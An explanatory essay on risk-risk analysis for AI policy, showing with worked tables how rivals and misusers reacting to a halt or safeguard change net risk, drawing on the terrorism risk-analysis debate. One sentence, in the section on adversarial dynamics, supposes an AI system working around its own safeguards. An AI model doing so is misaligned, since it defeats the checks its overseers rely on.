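# Weighing the Risks of AI Policies When Rivals and Misusers React

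## What risk-risk analysis assumes, and who reacts to AI policy

Risk-risk analysis is a method for judging whether a policy makes people safer overall, by comparing the risk it reduces with the risks it creates or raises. Regulators make such comparisons for medicines, pesticides, cars and drinking water. Governments now have to make them for artificial intelligence (AI) when they consider requiring safety tests before a company releases a powerful model, restricting exports of advanced chips, or ordering a developer to pause training of larger models.

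In AI policy, unlike in water treatment, rival companies, foreign governments and criminals can find out what a government has decided and change what they do. The size of the danger therefore depends partly on the policy being considered.

### Target risk, countervailing risk and the net comparison

Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, gave risk-risk analysis its basic terms. The *target risk* is the danger a policymaker sets out to reduce. A *countervailing risk* is a danger that the policy creates or increases. It can offset some or all of the policy's benefit, or leave people worse off than before.

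Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, wrote the comparison as a subtraction. (Iatrogenic harm is harm that treatment causes, such as an infection caught in hospital.) Let ΔTR be the size of the fall in the target risk and ΔCR the size of the rise in countervailing risks. The best policy is then the one with the largest value of

ΔTR − ΔCR.

Airbags are an example of this subtraction. Wiener cites figures from the US road safety regulator showing that by 1997, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, a net gain of 132 lives. A regulator who refused to cause any harm would have to reject them. One who asked only for more good than harm would accept them, but would just as readily accept a hypothetical design that saved 40 people and killed 39. Seeking the largest net gain avoids both mistakes and gives people a reason to find better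 options. A weaker airbag spares some children but saves fewer adults, while a "smart" airbag might protect more of both.

Some economists have used "risk-risk analysis" in a narrow sense, to mean the damage to health that follows when regulation makes households poorer. Wiener objected to conflating this with the broader sense, because a rule that costs nothing can still have dangerous side effects. Energy-saving measures, for example, may pay for themselves but also trap pollutants inside homes. The broad sense is the useful one for AI, since a policy's worst side effects may have little to do with its cost.

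Drinking water is one of the book's cases. Water systems add chlorine to kill the microbes that spread disease, but chlorine also reacts with organic chemicals in the water, and some of the products may cause cancer. In 1992 researchers pooled ten earlier studies and produced what the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported were the first good projections of the cancer risk.

If a regulator responds by cutting the chlorine, cancer is the target risk and waterborne disease is the countervailing risk. For each option (keep the chlorine, cut it, switch to ozone), the analyst lists the possible outcomes and gives each one a probability and a weight for how bad it is. The weights matter because people do not see all deaths as equally bad. Wiener cites a finding that, at equal odds, people prefer death by acute injury to death by cancer by a factor of about two. Ozone appears to be less carcinogenic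 than chlorine, but it controls pathogens less well. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, reports the chapter's conclusion that the extra disease from cutting chlorine would probably overwhelm any benefit. A later Canadian review, NCCEH's *Chlorination Disinfection By-Products in Drinking Water*, likewise holds that precautions against the by-products must never weaken protection against waterborne disease.

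### Where the fixed hazard comes in

Microbes in a reservoir do not react to a regulator's plan to lower the chlorine dose. The number that survive a given dose does not depend on that plan, so an analyst can measure it once and use it for every option. Floods are similar, since the chance of heavy rain upstream is the same whether or not a town builds a levee. Most drug side effects are similar too. A patient's allergy to penicillin, for example, does not depend on what the prescribing guideline recommends.

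A policy can still make these hazards worse. Levees, as Wiener points out, may worsen the floods they are meant to control, and overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria. But hydrologists can work out how water moves around a levee, and rivers and bacteria don't choose their responses by calculating what would serve them best.

In a *fixed-hazard estimate*, the analyst gives other parties' dangerous acts the same probability whichever policy the government chooses, treating a rival company's next move like tomorrow's rain. The formula ΔTR − ΔCR does not require this assumption. In Wiener's diagram of the decision, each option has its own set of probabilities, and an increase in other parties' dangerous acts would count as a countervailing risk like any other. The analyst introduces the assumption when filling in the numbers. It is easy to miss because a hazard that is the same under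 every option cancels out in the subtraction.

In *Endogenous Risk*, a set of lecture slides on financial systems, Danielsson (2024) contrasts roulette with poker. A player's bets don't affect the odds in roulette, but in poker they change what the other players do, and so change the odds. *Endogenous risk* is the poker kind, whose size depends on the policy because people respond to it.

Some of the risks in *Risk vs. Risk* are already endogenous, meaning that they depend on how people respond to the policy. Esty summarises the book's chapter on US fuel-economy standards for cars, which found several such effects. Cars that burn less petrol are cheaper to run, so people drive more. The standards make new cars more expensive, so people keep their older, less efficient ones for longer. The standards also led to smaller cars, which protect their occupants less well in a crash. Reactions like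 these take some work to estimate, but past mileage and sales figures help a great deal, because millions of drivers are responding to prices and hardly any of them are trying to thwart the regulator.

A *strategic adversary* is a party that observes a policy and changes its conduct in its own interest. It may be a single organisation with no long record of comparable choices, and some analysts doubt that probabilities are meaningful for such a party. Stern and Wiener (2006), in *Precaution Against Terrorism*, nonetheless applied the framework to security policy. They argued that governments should assess all the risks that a counterterrorism measure reduces or increases, and that acting on the worst case alone can create new dangers. They also observed that proposed health and environmental measures already had to pass such a review, while counterterrorism measures did not.

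### Rival states, rival developers and misusers

Three kinds of strategic adversary matter most for AI policy. The examples that follow are hypothetical.

A *rival state* competes with the government that makes the policy. Suppose one government caps the computing power its companies may use to train a model. A rival state sees a chance to take the lead and pays for a larger data centre.

A *rival developer* competes with the company that the policy restrains. Suppose the leading developer must hold back a model for six months of testing, and its nearest competitor shortens its own tests and launches earlier than planned to reach customers first. The competitor may mean no harm. It counts as an adversary here only because it reacts in its own interest, which differs from the regulator's.

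A *misuser* wants to do harm with AI or to profit from harm. Suppose a company starts checking the identity of customers who ask its model to find flaws in software. A criminal group that cannot pass the check downloads an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) and uses that to look for flaws instead.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a structured poll of specialists, with 272 participants from around the world. They judged weapons and cyberattacks, along with competitive dynamics, to be among the most severe of 24 risks. In a scenario where companies and governments adopt cost-effective safety measures, they expected all 24 risks to be less severe, but still gave five of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophe. The expected reduction in severity is a poor guide to what one government can achieve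 alone, because a government that restrains only its own developers still faces risks from those who don't take precautions.

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) makes the stronger claim that AI governance faces adversarial dynamics not found in other technologies, because AI can misuse itself. This would go too far if applied to human adversaries, since drug suppliers and terrorists also adapt to policy, but an AI system that worked around its own safeguards would be new. An analyst can count that danger in the developer's share of the risk and estimate human reactions separately.

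Regulators have an institutional reason to leave those reactions out. According to Esty, Graham and Wiener found that regulators most easily disregard a countervailing risk when it falls outside their mandate or affects people outside their jurisdiction. A foreign laboratory's response to a domestic halt meets the first condition and may meet the second. Wiener also quotes the policy scholar Howard Margolis on a common double standard, in which regulators assume the target risk is as bad as the flimsiest evidence allows but count a countervailing risk only to the extent that hard evidence proves it. Opponents of a halt can be unfair in the opposite direction, treating every reaction they fear from a rival as certain.

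### Displacement and race response

Reactions to a policy can raise danger elsewhere in two ways, which people arguing about AI policy often fail to distinguish. *Displacement* is activity that stops in one place and continues in another. If a government halts a developer, and the developer's engineers, customers and investors move to a foreign competitor, part of the halted work has moved abroad. The criminal group that switches to an open-weight model is also an example of displacement, because it commits the same crime with a different tool.

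A *race response* is a change in a rival's speed or care caused by a change in its position in the race. It can happen without any engineers, customers or money moving. If the leader stops, a rival might spend more or test less because it now has a chance at first place. It might instead take longer over its safety tests because it is under less pressure. A race response can therefore lower the danger as well as raise it, whereas displaced activity always adds some danger in the place where it arrives.

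An analyst needs different evidence to estimate displacement and a race response. Displacement depends on how much of the halted work can move and how careful the new host is compared with the old one. A race response depends on what the rival wants and what it believes about its own position. One halt can cause both at once. If the rival grows quickly after the halt, some of that growth comes from the leader's former staff and customers and some from the rival's own extra effort, so adding a full allowance for each effect would count part of the growth twice.

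It also matters where the extra harm lands. Esty sets out the four types of countervailing risk that Graham and Wiener distinguish:

| | Falls on the same people | Falls on different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of danger** | risk offset | risk transfer |
| **Different kind of danger** | risk substitution | risk transformation |

Suppose a halt makes an accident at a foreign laboratory more likely. If the accident would harm only people in that country, the halt has transferred risk to them, and a government that counts only its own citizens will see only the benefit. If the accident would spread across borders, as a cyberattack easily could, the effect is an offset, because the danger comes back to the people the halt was supposed to protect.

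### A halt, estimated with a fixed rival

The following example of the fixed-hazard estimate uses invented numbers. A government is considering holding its leading AI developer back for a year, while a rival outside the government's control works on the same kind of system.

The example measures risk in *points*. One point is one expected serious accident per hundred cases, so if a hundred governments faced this choice in identical circumstances, a developer that contributed 10 points would account for about ten serious accidents. Unlike probabilities, expected accidents add exactly. Two independent dangers with probabilities of 10% and 5% give a 14.5% chance that at least one happens, but the expected number of accidents is 0.15, or 15 points. Using a single kind of accident also avoids the problem of how to weight different harms, which came up with cancer and waterborne disease.

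| Source of risk | Without the halt | With the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 10 | 4 |
| Rival | 5 | 5 |
| Delay itself | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **10** |

The leader still contributes 4 points of risk under the halt because it keeps running the systems it has already released. The delay adds 1 point, perhaps because software that would have caught faults in hospitals and power grids arrives a year late. The target risk therefore falls by 6 points and the countervailing risk rises by 1, so the halt lowers total risk by 5 points.

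The gain is 5 points whether both of the rival's columns contain 2 or 50. This is convenient for a government that knows little about the rival, because it doesn't need to estimate how dangerous the rival is. It only needs to assume that the halt won't change the rival's conduct. But the rival will hear about the halt, probably on the day it is announced, and will have a year to respond. If the rival's 5 changes as a result, the gain may change too.

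## Whether a reacting adversary makes probability estimates meaningless

Some people would say an analyst cannot honestly give any number for the rival's risk under the halt, because the rival will make its own decision, perhaps after reading the analyst's report. Others would say the analyst only has to ask a more precise question.

People tend to confuse three claims in this argument, and they often prove the mildest and then conclude the strongest. The mildest is that a fixed-hazard estimate, which puts the same number for the rival in both columns of the table, estimates the wrong thing. A stronger claim is that each column has its own number, the risk from the rival if the government takes that option, and that these numbers are meaningful but hard to get. The strongest is that it is impossible to get any number at all.

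Risk analysts fought this out most fully over terrorism, after the US government put numbers on bioterrorism in 2006.

### The bioterrorism assessment and its critics

A 2004 presidential directive required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years. Its first Bioterrorism Risk Assessment ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would release them. The contractor, Battelle, based it on an *event tree*, a method from nuclear reactor safety. An event tree splits an accident into steps, gives each possible outcome of a step a probability, and multiplies the probabilities along each branch. In a reactor, a step might be a valve sticking. In the bioterrorism tree, some steps were the terrorists' own decisions, such as which target to hit and which pathogen to use, and experts assigned probabilities to those too.

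DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the review committee accepted that analysts can treat natural disasters as random, but said that treating terrorists' decisions the same way was a fundamental problem. It wrote that the probability of an adversary taking a course of action "should be an output of analysis, not an input". The committee advised the government not to base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it.

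Whether a probability is an input or an output matters as soon as the government acts. Suppose experts put the chance that attackers choose anthrax at 20%, and the government then stockpiles anthrax vaccine. If the 20% is an input, the analyst credits the vaccine with saving lives on the anthrax branches and leaves every other branch unchanged. But an attacker who has heard about the stockpile may pick a different agent. The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* adds, in its chapter on remedies, that the probabilities for terrorists' decisions in the department's assessment did not depend on how much damage each choice would do, although many terrorists aim to cause damage.

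*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), by Parnell, Borio and three other committee members, illustrates the complaint with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts filling in an event tree beforehand would have given a small probability to al-Qaeda choosing the World Trade Center and another to its choosing planes as the weapon. Multiplying these probabilities together, and then by the number of deaths, would have made the risk look insignificant. But a small number on one branch is no fault in itself, because any one detailed plot is unlikely and the analyst adds up the branches for all of them. The stronger objection is that attackers don't choose branches at random. They search for one that works, and a plot that was one among thousands on the analyst's tree can become nearly certain once they find it.

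A government should also spend its money differently depending on whether chance or an opponent decides which site suffers. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) solves the problem of dividing a limited budget between sites in both cases. When chance decides, the government should concentrate the money where it does the most good. When an opponent decides, it should spread the money to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither solution matches the common practice of giving each site a share in proportion to its risk.

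For example, suppose a strike on an undefended harbour would kill 100 people at North and 80 at South. Each million spent at a harbour would save 10 of the people there, and the budget is 6 million. If the danger is a storm with a 30% chance of hitting North and a 70% chance of hitting South, each million saves 3 expected lives at North and 7 at South, so all the money should go to South. If the danger is instead an attacker who can see the spending and wants to kill as many people as possible, that plan lets him kill 100 people at North. Spending 4 million at North and 2 million at South would limit the deaths to 60 whichever harbour he strikes.

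| Spending, in millions | Expected deaths from the storm | Deaths from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| North 0, South 6 | 44 | 100 |
| In proportion to storm risk (North 2.1, South 3.9) | 52 | 79 |
| North 4, South 2 | 60 | 60 |

Of the three plans, the best against the storm is the worst against the attacker, and vice versa. Zhuang and Bier (2007) made a related complaint that "all-hazards" planning in the United States, which looks for protections that work against every kind of emergency, doesn't explicitly consider how terrorists will respond.

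Even so, the committee said explicitly that probability theory suits the task and that no alternative is needed. It proposed three replacement models: a decision tree drawn from the terrorist's point of view, an optimisation in which defender and attacker move in turn, and a game-theoretic model. In each, the analyst works out the attacker's choice from his aims, and that choice can change when the defences change. The committee therefore objected to using one probability for all policies, and its replacement models assume that each policy can have its own.

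### A fresh estimate for each policy

DHS (2008) replied that the committee had misunderstood its work. It argued that intelligence analysts had already considered the terrorists' aims when they estimated probabilities, and recalled that committee member Stephen Pollock had defended this idea at a meeting in 2007. It also criticised the committee's decision tree and optimisation models. If the attacker in a model always picks the most damaging option, the modeller assumes that the attacker knows which option that is, but even the US government could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. DHS pointed out that terrorists act on the damage they expect to do, and that nobody had data on those expectations.

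This objection is fair, because an analyst who models the attacker's choice as an output still has to guess what the attacker wants and believes. The committee's partial answer was that its optimisation and game models assume the attacker wants to maximise whatever the defender wants to minimise. An attacker with some other aim will do the defender less harm than predicted, so the models err on the side of caution. That assumption may be tolerable for a misuser who wants casualties, but it works badly for a rival AI developer, who wants customers and prestige and has no reason to choose whatever causes the most accidents.

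DHS also commissioned a poll of seven specialists in risk and decision analysis. Five agreed that event trees and related methods are useful for terrorism. The two with reservations, Vicki Bier and Yacov Haimes, wanted to keep the probabilities and supplement those methods with others. The poll is weak evidence about the 2006 assessment, because DHS commissioned it during a dispute and the specialists were not necessarily familiar with the assessment. But it shows that respected people in the field thought such probabilities were worth having.

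Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, gave the fullest defence. They start from a common formula:

Risk = P(A) × P(S|A) × C.

P(A) is the probability of an attack, P(S|A) is the probability that an attack succeeds if it happens, and C is the loss if it succeeds. Analysts mostly agree that P(A) is the hardest to estimate. Ezell and colleagues deal with the reacting adversary by *conditioning*, which means stating the conditions under which a probability holds. Analysts estimate P(A) for a baseline of current defences and the terrorists' current aims and abilities, and estimate it again when the government adds a defence. Ezell and colleagues saw "no fundamental difference" between this and conditioning a probability for a natural hazard or an engineered system.

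Their example is equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles. According to an earlier analysis, it would strongly deter terrorists from using such missiles, so P(A) for a missile attack should fall once airliners carry it. They add that it is nearly impossible to tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence or changed their plans because of it. They would therefore show decision-makers the new estimate beside the baseline instead of replacing the baseline.

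This is a good argument for estimating a separate probability for each policy, though the timing is a problem. On a literal reading, Ezell and colleagues tell analysts to reassess once a defence is in place. But a government deciding whether to order a halt needs the estimate for a halt before ordering one, when there are no reports of the rival's reaction.

They also had an answer for people who would rather leave numbers out. In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible, told State Department staff that he meant odds of 65 to 35 in favour. They had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other authors what odds they had meant when they agreed to the wording, and the answers ran from 20–80 to 80–20. By avoiding a number, the authors had hidden a large disagreement from their readers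 and from one another.

### Where an opponent's probabilities come from

DHS wanted to ask experts for the probabilities of terrorists' actions, while the committee wanted to derive them from the terrorists' aims. Theorists had disagreed in much the same way in 1982. Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, argued that a player should treat an opponent's move like any other uncertain event. She should use whatever evidence she has to assign a probability to each move, then choose the action with the best expected result. John Harsanyi replied in the same journal that not every set of probabilities is reasonable when the opponent is also reasoning, and that the purpose of game theory is to identify the reasonable ones.

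Suppose a player of rock, paper, scissors believes that her opponent will choose rock 60% of the time. On Kadane and Larkey's view she should play paper, and if the opponent is a child who tends to play rock, this is sound advice. But if he is as shrewd as she is and can work out what she believes, he will expect paper and play scissors, so her 60% can't be right. The only probabilities consistent with this reasoning are those of an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. Here that means one third for each move.

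Both sides agreed that an opponent's moves have probabilities but disagreed about how to estimate them, so neither supports the claim that they can't be estimated. Which approach fits better depends on the adversary. A small criminal group may resemble the child, and a rival state with its own analysts may resemble the shrewd player, although ministries also have habits.

### What the attacker knows and the analyst doesn't

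Gerald Brown, a member of the committee, went further than it had. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argued that an attacker's choice depends on the attacker's own information, which may be better than the analyst's.

In the paper's main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Both sides know that attack A has a 30% chance of working and attack B a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it worked. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker cares only about carrying out an attack that works. An analyst who stops here will predict B and spend the whole budget defending against it.

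Now suppose that the attacker can research B first and learn for certain whether it would work. There is a 60% chance he finds that it would and tries B, and a 40% chance he finds that it wouldn't and tries A. Preparing only for B then saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while preparing lightly for both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000, plus 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). The analyst had the right chances of success for both attacks but chose the wrong defence.

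Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can research both attacks and who picks A if both would work. Their figures imply these expected deaths:

| What the attacker can find out | Chance he tries A | Chance he tries B | Deaths, heavy defence against B | Deaths, light defence against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
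| Whether each would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend *robust optimisation*, which here means choosing the light defence against both because its worst case is least bad. This choice leads to 60,000 more deaths when the attacker can learn nothing. A defender with some idea of the attacker's research might do better by weighting the rows by their probability. If only the top two rows are possible, preparing heavily for B is the better choice whenever the attacker has more than a 37.5% chance of learning nothing.

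Brown and Cox's own figures contradict their claim that the defender faces the lowest risk when the attacker can research both attacks. They reason that he will sometimes find that neither would work and so not attack. He does attack only 72% of the time, but every attack succeeds. His overall success rate is therefore 72%, the same as for an attacker who can research only B and higher than the 60% for an attacker who can learn nothing.

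The example is strong evidence that a single number misleads. But Brown and Cox worked out the probabilities in it by modelling what the attacker might learn, and they say they don't think such modelling is impossible. So the example supports the claim that the probability differs from one situation to another and is hard to estimate.

Another of their examples shows how past data can mislead. The figures, which are hypothetical, count successful attacks by well-trained ("elite") and ordinary attackers.

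| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

The defender has only the bottom row and concludes that A is about four times as likely to succeed, so it strengthens its defences against A. But B is the easier attack for both groups, and looks hard because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts on it. If the new defences push everyone from A to B, the attackers who switch become about twice as likely to succeed, and the overall success rate rises from 29% to 49%.

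An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose that criminals who use open-weight models mostly fail. This may be because the models are too weak to help them, or because the most capable criminals have so far preferred a company's better model. If the company shuts those capable criminals out and they switch to open-weight models, the past failure rate will be a poor guide to the future one.

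### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Brown and Cox argue separately that an adversary who reads the forecast can make it false or make it come true. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker skips the top two because the defender may be ready for them, skips the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed, and carries out the middle one. The attacks the experts called most likely now have a probability of zero, so the ranking is self-defeating. A different attacker, unsure what will work, attempts whatever the experts rank as most likely to succeed. That makes the ranking self-fulfilling, and Brown and Cox point out that a ranking from a random number generator would have done just as well.

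In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani asked whether a public forecast can be correct if people react to it. They showed that it can, under fairly general conditions, provided the forecaster knows how people will react. The forecaster needs to find a *self-consistent* forecast, one that comes true once published.

Suppose a government publishes a probability of attack, p, and the true probability then becomes

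0.8 − 0.6p.

Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the true probability 0.8 − 0.6p. The higher the forecast, the lower the risk, perhaps because attackers expect better defences. Publishing 0 leads to a true probability of 0.8, and publishing 0.8 leads to 0.32. The forecast matches the true probability when p = 0.8 − 0.6p, which gives p = 0.5. In this case, a forecaster who didn't know the rule but could observe the resulting probability could approach 0.5 by publishing that probability as the next forecast and repeating the process. Starting at 0.8, the forecasts would be 0.32, 0.61, 0.44, 0.54 and so on, converging on 0.5.

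The self-consistent forecast does not make people safest. Announcing that an attack is certain would cut its probability to 0.2, but the government would be badly wrong, and attackers would have less reason to believe its next forecast.

Now suppose the attacker strikes whenever the published p is below 0.5 and never otherwise. Then no published forecast is correct, because publishing 0.3 makes an attack certain and publishing 0.5 or higher prevents one. Grunberg and Modigliani's result doesn't apply because it requires a continuous reaction, one with no sudden jumps, and here the true probability jumps from 1 to 0 when the forecast reaches 0.5, without ever equalling the forecast.

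Even so, the attacker in this case is perfectly predictable. The analyst knows that publishing 0.3 brings an attack and that publishing 0.6 doesn't. She can write the correct probability in a memo that the attacker never sees, and her only difficulty is that no probability stays correct once she publishes it.

A self-consistent forecast can also become possible again if she is unsure where the threshold lies. Suppose she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. For a forecast p in that range, the probability of attack is (0.6 − p) / 0.2, which equals p when p = 0.5. She would not find this answer by correcting her forecast step by step, because each correction overshoots. If she publishes 0.49, the probability of attack is 0.55. If she then publishes 0.55, it falls to 0.25, and publishing 0.25 makes an attack certain.

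How much this matters for AI depends on who reads the estimate and why. A rival developer probably cares much more about whether the leader has to stop than about a figure in an impact assessment. Misusers might learn more from a published estimate if it revealed which safeguards the government considered weakest.

### Whether there is ever no number

*Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011), a reply to a critical letter from Ezell, gives the strongest statement of the claim that no probability can be estimated. Brown and Cox wrote that analysts cannot take account of what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts do. If the attacker's information divides up the possibilities more finely than the analyst's, the probabilities of the attacker's actions can be "mathematically unmeasurable" on the analyst's information.

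The phrase overstates the problem. The analyst can't compute the probability that the attacker would give after finishing his research, but she can average over everything he might have learned. In the example of the two attacks, an attacker who has researched B knows for certain which attack he will carry out. Brown and Cox correctly give the analyst, who doesn't know what he learned, a probability of 60% that it will be B.

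To take that average, the analyst needs a list of what the attacker might know, a weight for each item, and some idea of how he makes decisions. Sometimes she has none of these. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits for a day when his chance of success reaches a level he has chosen. A patient attacker sets the level high, waits longer and succeeds more often. P(S|A) therefore depends on this level, but the formula that Ezell and colleagues use doesn't include it. An analyst who knows nothing about the attacker's patience can still say what the risk would be for a patient attacker and for an impatient one, but she has no basis for reporting a single figure without a range.

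Brown and Cox also cite Philip Tetlock's research on political experts. They summarise it as finding that experts' probabilities for what other nations and leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. That would be a good reason to distrust the probabilities, but it can't show that they are meaningless, because nobody could check a meaningless forecast against events and find that it did worse than chance.

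They also quote a warning more relevant to policy comparisons, about the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, a US defence research project for predicting political crises. Its evaluation found that simple models, given recent events and a few facts such as population and terrain, could come close to the target of 80% accuracy. Yet a model that uses only recent events misses every new conflict and every end to one, because it always predicts that things will go on as they are. An analyst who asks how a rival will respond to a halt is trying to predict a change, so a good record from years of unchanged policy is weak evidence that she will predict the response correctly.

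A government can sometimes decide without a precise estimate. In the halt example, the rest of the table is fixed, so the halt lowers total risk by 10 points minus whatever the rival contributes under the halt. If the evidence puts the rival's contribution between 3 and 9 points, the halt lowers risk by 1 to 7 points. Brown and Cox note that information that cannot change a decision has no value, so a better estimate within that range would have no value for this choice. If the range is 3 to 12, the halt might raise total risk by 2 points, and it becomes worth finding out more about the rival.

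## How to write a reaction into the estimate

The table for the halt gave the rival 5 points whether or not the government held the leader back. To include the rival's reaction, the analyst needs a *response function*, a rule that specifies what another party does under each policy the government might choose. There are four main ways to get one, and each takes more work than the last.

Suppose the rival either speeds up, by rushing its training and cutting its tests, or carries on as before. It contributes 14 points of risk if it speeds up and 2 if it doesn't. The original 5 points was a weighted average of the two, with a 25% chance that the rival speeds up anyway: 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 2 = 5.

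### A separate probability for each policy

The easiest method is to ask experts how likely the rival is to speed up if the government does nothing, and how likely if it orders the halt. If they answer 25% and 50%, the rival contributes 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 2 = 8 points under the halt.

| Source of risk | Without the halt | With the halt |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 10 | 4 |
| Rival | 5 | 8 |
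| Delay itself | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **15** | **13** |

The halt still lowers total risk, but by 2 points instead of 5. More than half of the benefit in the fixed-hazard estimate came from assuming the rival would ignore the halt.

Many experts will be reluctant to defend 50% against 40% or 60%, and they may not have to. If q is the chance that the rival speeds up under the halt, the halt lowers total risk by

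15 − (4 + 1 + 2 + 12q) = 8 − 12q.

The halt's net benefit is zero when q, the chance that the rival speeds up, is two thirds. A policy's *break-even response* is the size of reaction at which its net benefit falls to zero. Above two thirds, the halt raises total risk, by 4 points if the rival is certain to speed up. So the experts only have to judge whether q is above or below two thirds, which is easier than estimating q.

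The two-thirds figure depends on the other numbers. If the chance that the rival speeds up without the halt is p instead of 25%, the benefit becomes 5 − 12(q − p), so it depends on how much the halt raises that chance. The halt breaks even when it adds about 42 percentage points. A rival that is already likely to rush is therefore a weak argument against a halt, because the halt can't make rushing much more likely. The result also changes if a rushing rival is more dangerous under the halt, perhaps because the leader has stopped publishing safety work that the rival would have used. If a rushing rival contributed 18 points instead of 14 under the halt, the break-even chance would fall to 50%, which is what the experts expect.

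This method needs only a probability for each option and the risk that follows from each reaction. Its weakness is that the experts do all their reasoning about the rival in their heads. Someone who answers "50%" may have thought carefully about the rival's finances or may have just picked the midpoint, and the answer doesn't show which. If the government then considers a six-month halt, the experts have to start again.

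Merrick and Parnell (2011), in *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, examined how much this method requires of experts. (PRA is probabilistic risk analysis, the family of methods that includes event trees.) They applied event trees, influence diagrams, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and combinations of these to one problem, screening shipping containers for radiological materials. They compared the methods' assumptions, the probabilities someone must supply, the resulting level of risk and what a risk manager could learn from each.

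They found that judging the probabilities of an attacker's choices directly is complex, particularly because the attacker adapts to the defender. Port officials who scan containers at one terminal, for example, have to judge where a smuggler would go instead under each scanning plan they are considering. Methods that model the attacker's decision break that judgement into smaller ones and show how the risk shifts when the defence changes. Because the comparison used illustrative examples, it is good evidence of what each method requires of its user but doesn't show which method best predicts what real smugglers do. Parnell had also helped to develop one of the methods he favoured.

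### A tree in which the adversary chooses

One way to write a reaction into the estimate is to use a defender–attacker–defender tree, which puts decisions in the order people make them. Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2010) use one in *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*. The defender acts before the attack, the attacker acts after seeing what the defender has done, and the defender then responds to the attack. The tree treats whether the attack succeeds, whether anyone detects it and how much harm it does as matters of chance. The paper illustrates the model with bioterrorism, using notional data, so its figures aren't estimates of the danger.

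In the National Research Council's anthrax version, the government might first buy 100 million doses of one of two vaccines, and after the attack it can hand out only what it has bought. An analyst solves such a tree backwards, working out the best response to each attack, then the attacker's best choice given those responses, and finally the best purchase given that choice.

In this small example with invented figures, the government can afford either a vaccine against agent A or better detection of both A and B. The expected deaths assume the government responds as well as it can after the attack. The fourth column is based on the views of experts who think the attacker will use A with 60% probability and B with 40%, whatever the government buys.

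| Government buys | Deaths if A | Deaths if B | Average at 60–40 | Deaths if the attacker picks the deadlier agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 700 | 880 | 1,000 |
| Vaccine against A | 300 | 700 | 460 | 700 |
| Better detection | 650 | 455 | 572 | 650 |

Detection is a better purchase than the vaccine, because an attacker who sees the vaccine switches to B. Fixed probabilities make the vaccine look best, and they also give too few deaths in every row. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009), a release about the paper, Parnell described both problems, saying that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may underestimate them.

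According to the release, the tree requires no major research programme on adversaries, only a willingness to see the problem differently. Parnell and colleagues would keep ordinary risk analysis for the attacker's capabilities, targets' weak points and the consequences of an attack. The release's claim is plausible for an attacker who wants as many deaths as possible, since the defender has to estimate the deaths anyway, but it is too optimistic for other adversaries, because somebody has to find out what they want. The analyst can also include only the options she has thought of. To discover what she has missed, the National Research Council suggested *red teaming*, a fairly cheap method in which people play the terrorists and try to win.

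In the halt example, suppose the rival speeds up whenever it expects a net gain from doing so. The analyst's best guess is that speeding up would lose the rival $2 billion without the halt and break even with it, because a stalled leader is easier to overtake. Without the halt, the rival keeps its current pace and total risk is 12 points. With the halt, the rival is exactly undecided. If the analyst raises her guess to a gain of $100 million, the rival speeds up and total risk is 19 points, 7 worse than with no halt. If she lowers it to a loss of $100 million, the rival doesn't speed up and the total is 7 points, 5 better than with no halt. A tree built on single best guesses can turn a small disagreement about the rival's profits into a 12-point difference in risk.

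Some analysts avoid guessing the adversary's aims by assuming that he will always do the most damage he can. In *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, Brown, Carlyle and Wood make this assumption and use a defender–attacker–defender model to find the spending plan that minimizes the damage from the worst attack. They call their purpose prescriptive rather than descriptive, meaning that they want to recommend prudent plans, not describe what attackers will do. The National Research Council defended the model's caution as "what good management does".

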